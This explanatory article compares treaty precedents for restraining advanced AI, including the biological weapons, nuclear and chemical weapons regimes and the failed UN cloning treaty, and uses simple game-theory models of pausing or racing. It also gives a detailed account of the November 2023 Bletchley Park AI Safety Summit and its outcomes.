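# Cloning, biological weapons and nuclear treaties as models for AI agreements, and the 2023 AI Safety Summit

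## The idea of copying earlier treaties for AI

States have a few times agreed to give up or limit a dangerous technology. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), opened for signature in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans weapons made from germs or toxins. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), opened for signature in 1968 and in force since 1970, is meant to support non-proliferation, which means stopping a weapon or capability from spreading to more states or groups. Many countries also forbid cloning human beings. In recent years, researchers, campaigners and some heads of AI companies have proposed that governments restrain advanced AI in a similar way. Their main concerns are frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The British government held an AI Safety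 Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 partly to start such coordination.

### Why one country's restraint is not enough

The argument for agreements between states starts from the fact that harm from AI can cross borders. Criminals in one country can misuse a model built by a company in another, and if developers lost control of a superintelligence, both their own country and its rivals would suffer. More than 20 governments, including those of the United States and China, accepted in a joint declaration at Bletchley that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature". Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) quote that line at the start of *Governing dual-use technologies*, their study of five security agreements.

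A government can accept all this and still refuse to act alone. If it slows its own companies and a rival does not, much of the danger remains and the rival gains ground. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each would do better still if only the others did.

The AI company Anthropic made a version of this argument in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments. In earlier versions, the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic had dropped that pledge and cited an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to GovAI's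 *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company mainly justified the change by citing a collective action problem. Anthropic (2026) wrote that the strongest safeguards might be impossible without collective action, but it also blamed ambiguous tests of what its models can do and an anti-regulatory political climate.

A company that sells AI has an obvious interest in reasoning this way, but the same argument is also made in national politics. Chatham House observes that people who call for a slowdown are often told that their country would lose the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes as typical a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that a pause by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

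### The choice in numbers

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models the problem as a game in which two countries each decide whether to pause or advance their most capable AI. Gan assigns a value of 1 to survival and 4 to control over the technology. The countries split control evenly unless one advances alone and takes all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. A country's payoff is the value it holds times the chance of survival, minus its costs, so a joint pause gives each country 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The table lists country A's payoff first.

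| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

A does better by advancing, whatever B does. If B pauses, A gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If B advances, A gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. The same is true for B, so both advance and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

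A written promise doesn't change these numbers, but inspection does if the other country acts on what it finds. Suppose both countries have promised to pause, A secretly advances, and B finds out in time with probability *p*. B then restarts its own programme, because racing (1.0) beats waiting (0.6), and A also gets 1.0. If B finds out too late, A gets 3.2. Cheating is therefore worth 1.0 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*) to A on average. Honest compliance is worth 2.5, so it is the better choice when *p* is above about 0.32, or roughly a one-in-three chance of timely discovery.

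In Gan's game, the only punishment for cheating is that the race resumes. If sanctions cut a cheat's payoff by a further 1.0, the chance of discovery needed to deter cheating would fall to about 22%. Penalties can therefore replace some inspection, as long as a potential cheat believes they will be imposed.

Even at the 32% threshold, a country that cheats anyway still succeeds about two times in three, and if each side expects the other to race, both will still race. Neither country will accept monitoring that costs more than it gains from the deal, which here is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. The necessary monitoring costs each side about 0.86 at the start of a pause, but by month 24 it costs 1.8 and the deal is no longer worth having. The cost rises because compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI, keeps growing. A secret programme that starts later has more compute and catches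 up sooner, so inspectors have less time to find it. Gan chose the figures for illustration and says there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control.

The result depends heavily on one of those choices, the chance of catastrophe when a single country advances. If that chance is 40% instead of 20%, advancing alone yields only 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.2, which is less than the 2.5 from a joint pause. Each country then prefers to pause if the other does, but would still race if the other races. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence has this form, which they call a trust dilemma. Inspectors in a trust dilemma mainly have to reassure each country that the other is complying, since neither wants to cheat if the other complies.

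Roussel and colleagues argue that either picture can hold, depending on what governments fear. In their model of a leader and a laggard, each government will pause whatever the other does if both fear losing control of AI far more than losing the race. If their fears are reversed, both will race, especially when they are nearly level. The trust dilemma falls between these extremes, as does a case in which the leader pauses and the laggard takes the opportunity to race. The researchers think the room for a moratorium is small but growing as more people take the risk seriously. Much of their evidence comes from open letters and opinion polls, which only indirectly indicate what a government would do. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, the law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) go further, arguing that mutual restraint is already the rational choice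 for both the United States and China.

### What an agreement contains

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave the standard definition of arms control in 1961. According to Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement*, they defined it as all military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, less violent or less expensive to prepare for. Such an agreement needs an obligation, a way for parties to check whether others keep it (verification), a response to cheating and a reason to join.

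The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has all of these, and Wasil and colleagues describe how they work.

- **Obligation.** Members may not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any that they hold.
- **Verification.** A standing body in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, makes routine inspections and can also investigate an accusation against a particular state.
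- **Response to cheating.** After Syria used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections, the members suspended some of its rights and privileges.
- **Reason to join.** Members receive help with the peaceful uses of chemistry.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes peaceful nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites. It applies "safeguards", which are accounting and inspections to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The agency cannot punish violations, but it can report them to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. Because different bodies handle inspection and enforcement, an agreement can be strong in one and weak in the other.

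Proposed AI agreements reuse elements of earlier treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes assurance against secret AI projects a key aim, and lists economic sanctions as one way to get reluctant states to join.

A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that ratify it under international law. A declaration, such as the Bletchley Declaration, is a joint political statement that creates no legal duty. A norm is an expectation about proper conduct that states may follow without a written agreement; the usual example is the non-use of nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Even a binding treaty may have no formal process for inspections, as is the case with the Biological Weapons Convention.

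### Why arms control is rare

Vaynman counts about 225 written arms control agreements since 1713, including political and military agreements as well as treaties. They have been only slightly more common than wars between states. This low number needs explaining if restraint saves everyone money and reduces danger.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of cheating does not fully explain why states make so few arms control agreements. A state could allow enough inspection that its rival would see any violation at once and would hardly need to trust it. But inspectors see more than what they came to check. An agreement therefore has to be transparent enough to reassure the inspecting side and secure enough to keep that side from learning how to defeat its host, and sometimes no level of access does both.

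In a hypothetical case, country B has promised not to carry out any very large training run, the computation that produces an AI model from data, measured in operations (FLOP). B has ten data centres that could host one, and its intelligence services use several of them. Inspectors from country A may visit some of the ten, which they pick at random. If B hides one forbidden run, three visits give A a 30% chance of finding it, and four give 40%. Under Gan's payoffs, A needs about 32%, so it insists on four. But each visit also teaches A something about B's defences. If, after four visits, A would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the deal, B will permit three at most, and the talks will fail even though neither side wants to race. If the inspectors instead use an instrument that reports only whether a forbidden run is under way, and this halves what each visit reveals,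 B can safely permit six visits, and the two sides can agree on any number from four to six.

Coe and Vaynman's most striking real case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. To confirm the suspension, inspectors had to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and question the Special Security Office, which had concealed the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. The United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed both kinds of inspection, American officials took this as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

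Other scholars reply that no inspection could have proved the absence of weapons. Coe and Vaynman point to the Iraq Survey Group, which did settle the question, though after American and allied troops had occupied Iraq.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspectors, because battleships took years to build and spies and newspapers could watch the work. Limits on aircraft failed. Aircraft factories were dual use, meaning they had both civilian and military uses, and only close inspection could tell the two apart. Britain refused such inspection because it would have revealed how far its stocks of war material had run down, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

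Coe and Vaynman's remaining cases come from the Cold War. The arms races in all these settings account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but that figure does not measure how much of the arming this one obstacle caused.

The theory gives some cause for worry about AI agreements. Coe and Vaynman expect a capability to be hardest to limit when it is small, quick to build and similar to civilian goods, or when it is located near other secrets. They consider cyber weapons harder to limit than warships. Gan's monitoring cost includes only resources, so the harm from exposed secrets would be additional.

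Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies the trade-off to a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. He adds that both sides must want restraint, or at least warning, and that inspection techniques cannot create that desire. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on parity, or rough equality between rivals in what the agreement limits. If a lead in AI could become a lasting monopoly, the leader would have little reason to sign. Daley therefore borrows methods from arms control but not its strategy.

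### Who draws on which precedent

Campaigners for outright bans tend to cite the precedents of cloning and biological weapons. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, cited both in a talk reported in Nextgov's *'Team Human' vs. AI*. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a September 2025 campaign for binding prohibitions on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI, also cited both. People who want to supervise AI development more often cite nuclear institutions. OpenAI's leaders proposed a body like the IAEA in 2023, and Cullen O'Keefe modelled his 2024 "Chips for Peace" plan on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace".

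*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language articles, preprints and policy reports that are mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly draw lessons from the nuclear domain. Hatz searched academic databases and the web, then followed up the reference lists of the works she selected. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only called for existing law to cover AI weapons. Nearly all of the 43 come from people who already thought the comparison worth making, so the review is more useful for learning how scholars use the analogy than for judging how often it is right.

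Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and safety regulation within a single country. The last group draws on the regulation of nuclear power stations and is the most optimistic. The works on institutions repeatedly discuss verification, and several conclude that inspectors should count chips because software is hard to inspect.

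Critics say that AI and nuclear weapons differ too much for the analogy to be useful, since AI is general-purpose, largely private and made of software. Hatz accepts these differences but still finds three uses for the analogy. First, terms from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence and stability, help analysts say exactly where an AI race would differ from the Cold War. Analysts can also draw warnings from nuclear history, even where the technologies differ. If a safeguard worked only because uranium is a physical material, designers of AI agreements learn not to rely on its equivalent. Lastly, nuclear history widens the range of ideas that people will take seriously. In the 1940s the physicist Niels Bohr proposed international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt, and governments went on to debate it. Those plans came to nothing, so although they are evidence that states will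 discuss giving up control of a powerful technology, they are rather weak evidence that states will do it.

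## The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, November 2023

The first international summit on AI safety took place at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union met AI companies, academics and civil society groups. The governments issued a joint declaration and planned a scientific report, and some agreed to a voluntary arrangement for testing new models, but no government accepted a legal duty to limit AI.

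### How the summit came about

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. The institute called for governments to step in if the labs did not pause quickly. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, according to TIME, but no pause followed. In May, hundreds of AI experts, including the heads of leading AI companies, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

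Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic that month. He announced the summit on 7 June. The UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, referred to the experts' warning of the week before and said that participants would "agree safety measures to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks from AI".

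A week after the summit, Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of Sunak's two representatives for it, explained the hurry to MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, transcript, 2023). GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and Clifford expected companies to release models in 2024 with 10 to 100 times as much investment. Nobody, including the developers, could predict what those models would be able to do.

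### What the government meant by a beginning

Early press reports hinted at a new international institution. ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023) mentioned hopes for a global regulator based in Britain and a research centre in the style of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. A few days later, Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023) previewed a speech that would present Britain as a potential home for such a regulator. Neither idea was among the five objectives that the UK government published on 4 September:

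- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and the need for action
- a process for further international collaboration, including support for national and international frameworks
- safety measures for individual organisations to take
- areas for joint research, such as evaluating models and developing standards
- examples of how safe AI could be used for good around the world

Officials promised "practical next steps" and a roadmap for longer-term action. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) called the event "only the beginning of a global process" to identify, evaluate and eventually mitigate the risks. Officials also welcomed voluntary measures as an interim arrangement while understanding of the technology improved.

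A week before the summit, Sunak (2023) argued in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that countries needed a shared understanding of AI's risks before they could tackle them together. The summit would therefore aim for an international statement on the risks, and a panel of experts would keep that understanding up to date. He modelled the panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. The plan did not include binding rules. Sunak said Britain would not "rush to regulate", because it was hard to write sensible laws for something people did not yet fully understand. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023), published the same day as the speech, correctly predicted that the summit would not deliver a new international regulatory framework, but described the summit as a possible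 first step.

None of the government's main announcements before the summit mentioned a treaty. When an MP asked Clifford afterwards whether the declaration was binding, he replied, "It is not a treaty." He also said that in the summer the organisers would probably have been happy just to put AI safety on the international agenda. That was a much less ambitious goal than the agreed safety measures in the June press release. The government's second objective mentioned international frameworks, which left room for a later treaty, but the government had not committed to seeking one.

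### The agenda and the guest list

The organisers focused on the misuse of frontier AI, such as for help with a biological or cyber attack, and on loss of control over advanced systems. They left bias, misinformation and mass automation mainly to national governments and existing international forums, including the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Council of Europe, to avoid duplicating their work.

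They also wanted a small meeting and planned for about 100 participants, but about 150 came. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) listed the European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, the UN secretary-general António Guterres and the US vice-president Kamala Harris among the participants, although President Biden did not attend. All the G7 countries took part, as did Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. Russia, a party to the main nuclear arms control agreements with the United States, was not on the list of countries represented.

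China's invitation was contentious. In June the government had spoken of "likeminded allies" developing a framework together, which would have left China out. By October Sunak was defending the invitation, arguing that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage every leading AI power. An agreement among allies alone would have done little to ease their fear of falling behind China.

### What the Declaration contains

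The participating governments agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) on the first day. They named intentional misuse and unintended problems of control as the main sources of risk from frontier AI. They were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about the possibility that frontier systems would amplify disinformation. They accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and also called for work on fairness, privacy, bias and other problems that AI already raises. The declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "superintelligence", although Sunak had raised both ideas in his speech the week before.

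The signatories resolve to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on these risks. Their agenda is to build a shared scientific understanding of the dangers and to develop risk-based policies in each country, which may differ according to national circumstances. They also promise to support an international network of safety research and say they look forward to meeting again in 2024. They assign developers of unusually powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encourage them to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

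Almost nothing in the Bletchley Declaration resembles the operative provisions of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Signatories may train models of any size and release them to anyone. The declaration provides for no inspections, no body to hear complaints, and no penalty for governments that ignore it. The phrases "where appropriate" and "as appropriate" occur five times.

Even the definition of frontier AI would be hard to use in a binding agreement. It covers models that match or exceed "today's most advanced models", so the standard changes with every major release, and the text gives no test for whether a particular model meets it. Governments had a more measurable option. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the American executive order on AI, issued the same week, exempted models below a certain amount of training compute from its reporting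 requirements. A compute threshold is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can at least tell whether a training run exceeds it.

The Declaration was more useful as diplomacy. Clifford said that a shared description of frontier AI had been contentious before the process began, and that the organisers had to keep the text "relatively high-level" while finding common ground with China. CSIS saw China's participation as a gain because it gave governments a common language for discussing shared interests. Negotiators would need such a language before they could draft any limit, but sharing a language would not make them want a limit. New Zealand joined the Declaration in October 2024.

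### Testing by governments

On the second day the organisers held two parallel sessions. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, chaired a session on the planned scientific report for all the countries, including China. Sunak chaired the other, for "like-minded" governments and the leading developers. It included the European Union and ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and its subsidiary Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

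This smaller group agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments recognise that they have a growing role in making sure outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release. The tests should cover capabilities that threaten national security, public safety or society. Governments would plan to invest in the necessary expertise, "depending on their circumstances", and to share results with other countries where it was safe.

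Clifford gave two reasons for involving governments. The first was that companies do not know enough about the most extreme biological and cyber threats to test for them properly. The second was that competition discourages long testing. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before release, when it had no serious rival in chatbots, but Clifford expected commercial pressure to make such a delay much harder to accept next time. A common testing requirement could ease that pressure by slowing every developer equally.

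However, the arrangement fell short of a common requirement. The statement has no provision for what should happen if a model fails a test. Clifford called it a non-binding agreement and conceded that in theory the parties could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". Access was also limited, as Britain was not asking for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Clifford said that testers needed a model in the form the public would get, so a chatbot could be tested as a chatbot, but a model intended for open release would need testing in full.

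China's absence from Sunak's session led to reports that it had refused to sign up to testing. Clifford denied any disagreement. He said the organisers had always intended a session for like-minded countries only, because Chinese and Western AI companies served separate markets and intrusive testing depended on long-standing security cooperation. He added that Chinese rules on AI companies were already stricter than Western ones, partly for political reasons. He thought China was unlikely ever to come under the same testing regime, although standards might align over time.

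This explanation is plausible, but it leaves the largest gap in the summit's results. The United States and China, the two countries most often described as racing each other, both signed the general text, but only the United States joined the agreement on testing. Even if every participant kept its word, the American government would learn nothing from these tests about Chinese models, and the Chinese government would learn about American models only if the testers chose to share their findings.

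### The British and American safety institutes

Sunak launched the UK AI Safety Institute on the second day. It grew out of a government taskforce under Ian Hogarth that had already begun recruiting researchers. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it would test new frontier models before and after release for dangers ranging from bias to loss of control. It would have priority access to a new British supercomputer, and its first partners were Singapore and the new American institute. Emran Mian, the senior official responsible for digital technology, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the institute had £100 million for that financial year and the next, and that the government would maintain this level of funding until the end of the decade. He also said that the institute was not yet fully operational.

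Harris had announced the US AI Safety Institute a day earlier, in a speech at the American embassy in London. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. CSIS describes the two institutes as complementary. The American one would turn NIST's existing guidance on AI risk into practical evaluations and advice for federal agencies that write rules, while the British one would focus on research and share its findings internationally. Their budgets differed greatly. In May 2024, the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* put the American institute's annual budget at $10 million.

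Neither institute resembled the IAEA. The British institute was a national body that relied on companies' consent to see their models. It could still build up a government staff who know how to test models, which an inspectorate would need.

### The scientific report and the next summits

All the countries at Bletchley agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, agreed to chair it. Each country would nominate experts to an advisory panel, and Clifford said the organisers had asked for people without large commercial interests. The report would summarise existing research and identify priorities for more, but not recommend policies. An MP asked whether a document that needed the agreement of 28 countries would be out of date on arrival. Clifford answered that this worry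 was why the organisers had pushed for another summit after six months instead of a year. The report's first full edition appeared in January 2025.

South Korea agreed to co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France agreed to host the next in-person summit a year after Bletchley. Clifford said both had accepted on the understanding that these would be AI safety summits, but that the hosts would decide.

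Participants also left harder questions to those meetings. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), several suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing. Others proposed that governments test models early in training runs, or that some models be presumed dangerous until their developers prove them safe. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, called for an international AI organisation under the United Nations. The governments at Bletchley did not agree to negotiate any stronger rules.

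### What campaigners had asked for

In *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit*, Brakel (2023) wrote that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted the summit to establish a common understanding of how severe and urgent the risks were, recognise that some solutions required a unified global response, and embrace urgent government intervention, including binding law where appropriate. The Declaration went a good way towards the first two aims. On the third, governments accepted a role in testing but did not agree to any new law.

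Brakel also supplied a draft declaration, which makes a more exact comparison possible.

| FLI's draft | Result at Bletchley |
|---|---|
| Meet every six months | A virtual summit within six months and an in-person one after a year |
| Increase public funding for safety research | Some governments planned to invest; Britain funded its institute |
| Require independent audits before the release of potentially dangerous systems | Voluntary testing, agreed by ten countries, the EU and the leading Western companies |
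| Monitor organisations with large amounts of compute | No commitment |
| Restrict the open release of powerful models | A debate, left for later summits |
| Set up a working group to design a global agency | No working group |

Others wanted a treaty at once. *Urging an International AI Treaty*, *Urging an International AI Treaty*

 is an open letter that signatories released on the eve of the summit. They asked for international limits on the compute used to train any one model, with a procedure for lowering the limits as better algorithms achieve more with less. They also wanted a joint safety laboratory, shared access to safe models so that countries would have less reason to race, and a commission to monitor compliance. Content Engine's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023) quotes Bengio, who wanted governments to agree that companies building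 systems above some level of compute must show them to be safe. Two days later, Sunak named him chair of a report that would make no recommendations.

In the same weeks, *Taking control* (2023) also called for a global compute cap. A paper by leading researchers, summarised in PYMNTS's *Top AI researchers demand one third of funding for AI safety regulation*, called for companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The summit adopted neither proposal.

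A two-day meeting with no mandate to negotiate could hardly have produced a treaty, so the lack of one is weak evidence of what governments might eventually accept. The lack of a working group is better evidence, because FLI had proposed one weeks in advance, and it would have been easy to set up and would have bound nobody.

### Criticism and the organisers' replies

Many critics thought the summit focused on the wrong risks. On 30 October, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International, Mozilla and trade union federations from several continents, sent Sunak an open letter. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes their description of a "closed door event" preoccupied with remote dangers from systems whose makers now sought to shape the rules. The signatories pointed to people already losing jobs through algorithmic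 decisions or being unfairly profiled when they applied for loans. Britain's national academies welcomed the summit's progress but also wanted action on near-term risks.

Mian replied that press reports had greatly exaggerated the split between present and future risks, and that civil society groups had attended. Clifford added that a summit presentation on bias showed a model giving less ambitious advice when the user's questions hinted at a working-class background. The summit evidently covered present harms better than the letter's signatories had expected. Their complaint about influence is harder to dismiss, because the only agreement on testing came from a session with the companies whose products were at issue.

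Clifford rejected the charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. He said that scrutiny would fall on a few very large developers, and that small firms that only used their models would face no new burden. That answers the fear that big companies were using safety rules to shut out small ones. It does not address the fact that the scrutiny was voluntary, which let the big companies decide how much to accept.

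Other critics wanted firmer action from governments. In Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute disputed Sunak's claim that AI was too poorly understood to regulate, citing years of research on its workings and risks. Greg Clark, who chaired the parliamentary committee, pointed out that the United States had set detailed new requirements for federal agencies, while the British government's legislative programme included no AI bill. Mian answered that the government had seen no evidence that existing regulators lacked the powers they needed. Brakel had urged Britain to bring forward its own AI legislation, and without it Britain was poorly placed to ask other countries for binding rules.

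In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that the summit's achievements would "tip the balance in favour of humanity". Six months later, 25 leading experts on AI and its governance, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, wrote in *Science* that governments had still done too little. They called for mandatory risk assessments with enforceable consequences, and for governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it if necessary. One of them, Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto, told the University of Oxford that countries should agree to restrict the development and use of AI, as they had done with nuclear and biological weapons, and should require information sharing to monitor compliance.

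## Human cloning: national bans and a failed UN treaty

There is no reliable report of a cloned human, almost 30 years after scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep. Some campaigners against superintelligence cite this as evidence that people can refuse a powerful technology. Between 2001 and 2005, governments tried and failed to agree on a UN treaty banning human cloning. It is now covered by a non-binding declaration, a European treaty with limited membership, and national laws that differ widely.

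### How cloning works

To clone a mammal, scientists replace the nucleus of an egg cell with the nucleus of a body cell from the animal they want to copy. An electric shock makes the egg start dividing, and it grows into an embryo with almost the same genes as the animal being copied. This technique is called somatic cell nuclear transfer.

In reproductive cloning, the embryo goes into a womb and develops into a baby. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, scientists let the embryo grow for five or six days and then take stem cells from it, which can turn into many kinds of tissue. They hoped to grow replacement tissue that a patient's immune system would accept. Langlois (2017) points out in *The global governance of human cloning* that the distinction means little to people who think human life begins at fertilisation, because for them research cloning also creates a human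 being and then destroys it.

Dolly the sheep, born at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh in July 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. When the news came out in February 1997, people immediately began discussing human clones. Greely (2020), in *Human reproductive cloning*, recalls talk of designer babies and armies of cloned slaves, and governments rushing to ban something nobody had yet tried. More sober worries were that a cloned child might feel burdened by knowing how the original's life had gone, or have parents who expected a repeat of it. Defenders of cloning appealed to reproductive freedom and the needs of infertile couples, but Langlois found that both sides mostly agreed it was too dangerous to attempt for the time being.

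The Roslin team made 277 attempts to combine an egg with a body cell. According to *The Scope and Nature of the Inquiry*, 29 of these began to grow as embryos, and only one became a healthy lamb. Primates were even harder to clone. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon used more than 15,000 monkey eggs in its cloning research without producing a baby monkey. In January 2018 a Chinese team led by Qiang Sun and Zhen Liu reported two live births from about 80 cloned embryos and six pregnancies.

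### The UN talks, 2001 to 2005

By 2001 the fertility specialists Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos had said they would clone a human, as had the Raëlians, a religious group that believed aliens had commanded it to do so. That year France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly to work on a binding treaty against reproductive cloning. They left out research cloning, on which governments disagreed.

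This narrow scope was meant to make agreement easier, but it became the main obstacle. A group of states led by Costa Rica and the United States wanted to ban all human cloning because they feared that a treaty against reproductive cloning alone would imply approval of cloning embryos for research. Belgium, Britain and other states that wanted to allow such research could not accept a total ban. Both groups opposed the birth of cloned children, but each preferred no treaty to the other group's treaty, so neither could get one.

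In November 2003 the Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the question for two years. The Assembly later cut the delay to one year, but the two groups came no closer to agreement. Delegates gave up on a treaty and turned to a declaration instead.

The General Assembly adopted the United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning on 8 March 2005, with 84 votes in favour, 34 against and 37 abstentions. Fewer than half of the UN's 191 members therefore supported it, although it was not binding. The Assembly asked governments to outlaw all human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and the protection of human life. A government that regards every cloned embryo as a human life can read this as a total ban, while one that sees no conflict between embryo research and human dignity can read it as permission to continue such research. Langlois reports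 that experts consider the declaration too weak either to stop rogue scientists or to help legitimate ones.

The talks failed because governments could not agree on how much related research to ban alongside the cloning of babies. The reasons that usually defeat arms control were not to blame. No government wanted to clone babies while its rivals held back, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and the dispute was not about inspectors who might see too much. An AI treaty could run into the same difficulty if some states wanted to prohibit only superintelligence and others also wanted to restrict many present uses of AI.

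### The European protocol and UNESCO's attempts

Europe already had a binding protocol, which the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened for signature in 1998. It forbids creating a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. By 2016 only 23 of the Council's 47 members had ratified it. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also prohibits reproductive cloning, but it applies only to EU law.

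UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, took up the question again in 2008. It has two bioethics committees, one of independent experts and one of government representatives. A working group of the experts recommended a binding treaty that year. In 2009, after government representatives warned of another quarrel, the group recommended only more dialogue, but in 2010 it called for a treaty or moratorium. American delegates were puzzled to see the idea back. Germany and Brazil also preferred to leave things as they were, and one expert asked why they considered a treaty premature in 2010 when they had thought it timely in 2001.

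By 2011 the experts themselves were divided. Their outgoing chair believed that consensus would always be impossible because the disagreement was about the moral status of the early embryo. UNESCO dropped the idea, then revived it. In 2015 the experts recommended a binding ban on reproductive cloning, and the government committee, which had resisted for years, called their draft recommendations "pertinent and timely". Even so, UNESCO did not start drafting a treaty, and cloning did not appear in the experts' work programme for 2016–2017.

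Langlois attended several of these meetings and places much of the blame on how UNESCO ran them. One public session on cloning lasted little more than an hour, and the experts' insistence on consensus gave every member a veto. She suggests workshops, shared examples of national laws and voluntary pledges, similar to the methods climate negotiators adopted after their 2009 Copenhagen conference failed. Better meetings might have helped in 2011, but poorly run meetings do not explain why the experts and governments still did nothing after 2015, when they agreed. A likelier reason is that nobody was producing clones, so governments felt no urgency.

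### National laws

Many countries have banned reproductive cloning, research cloning or both. According to Greely, many others have never banned cloning a person. UNESCO's working groups were especially concerned about developing countries without rules, and several of those countries said they wanted a treaty to guide them, though not always one that prohibited cloning.

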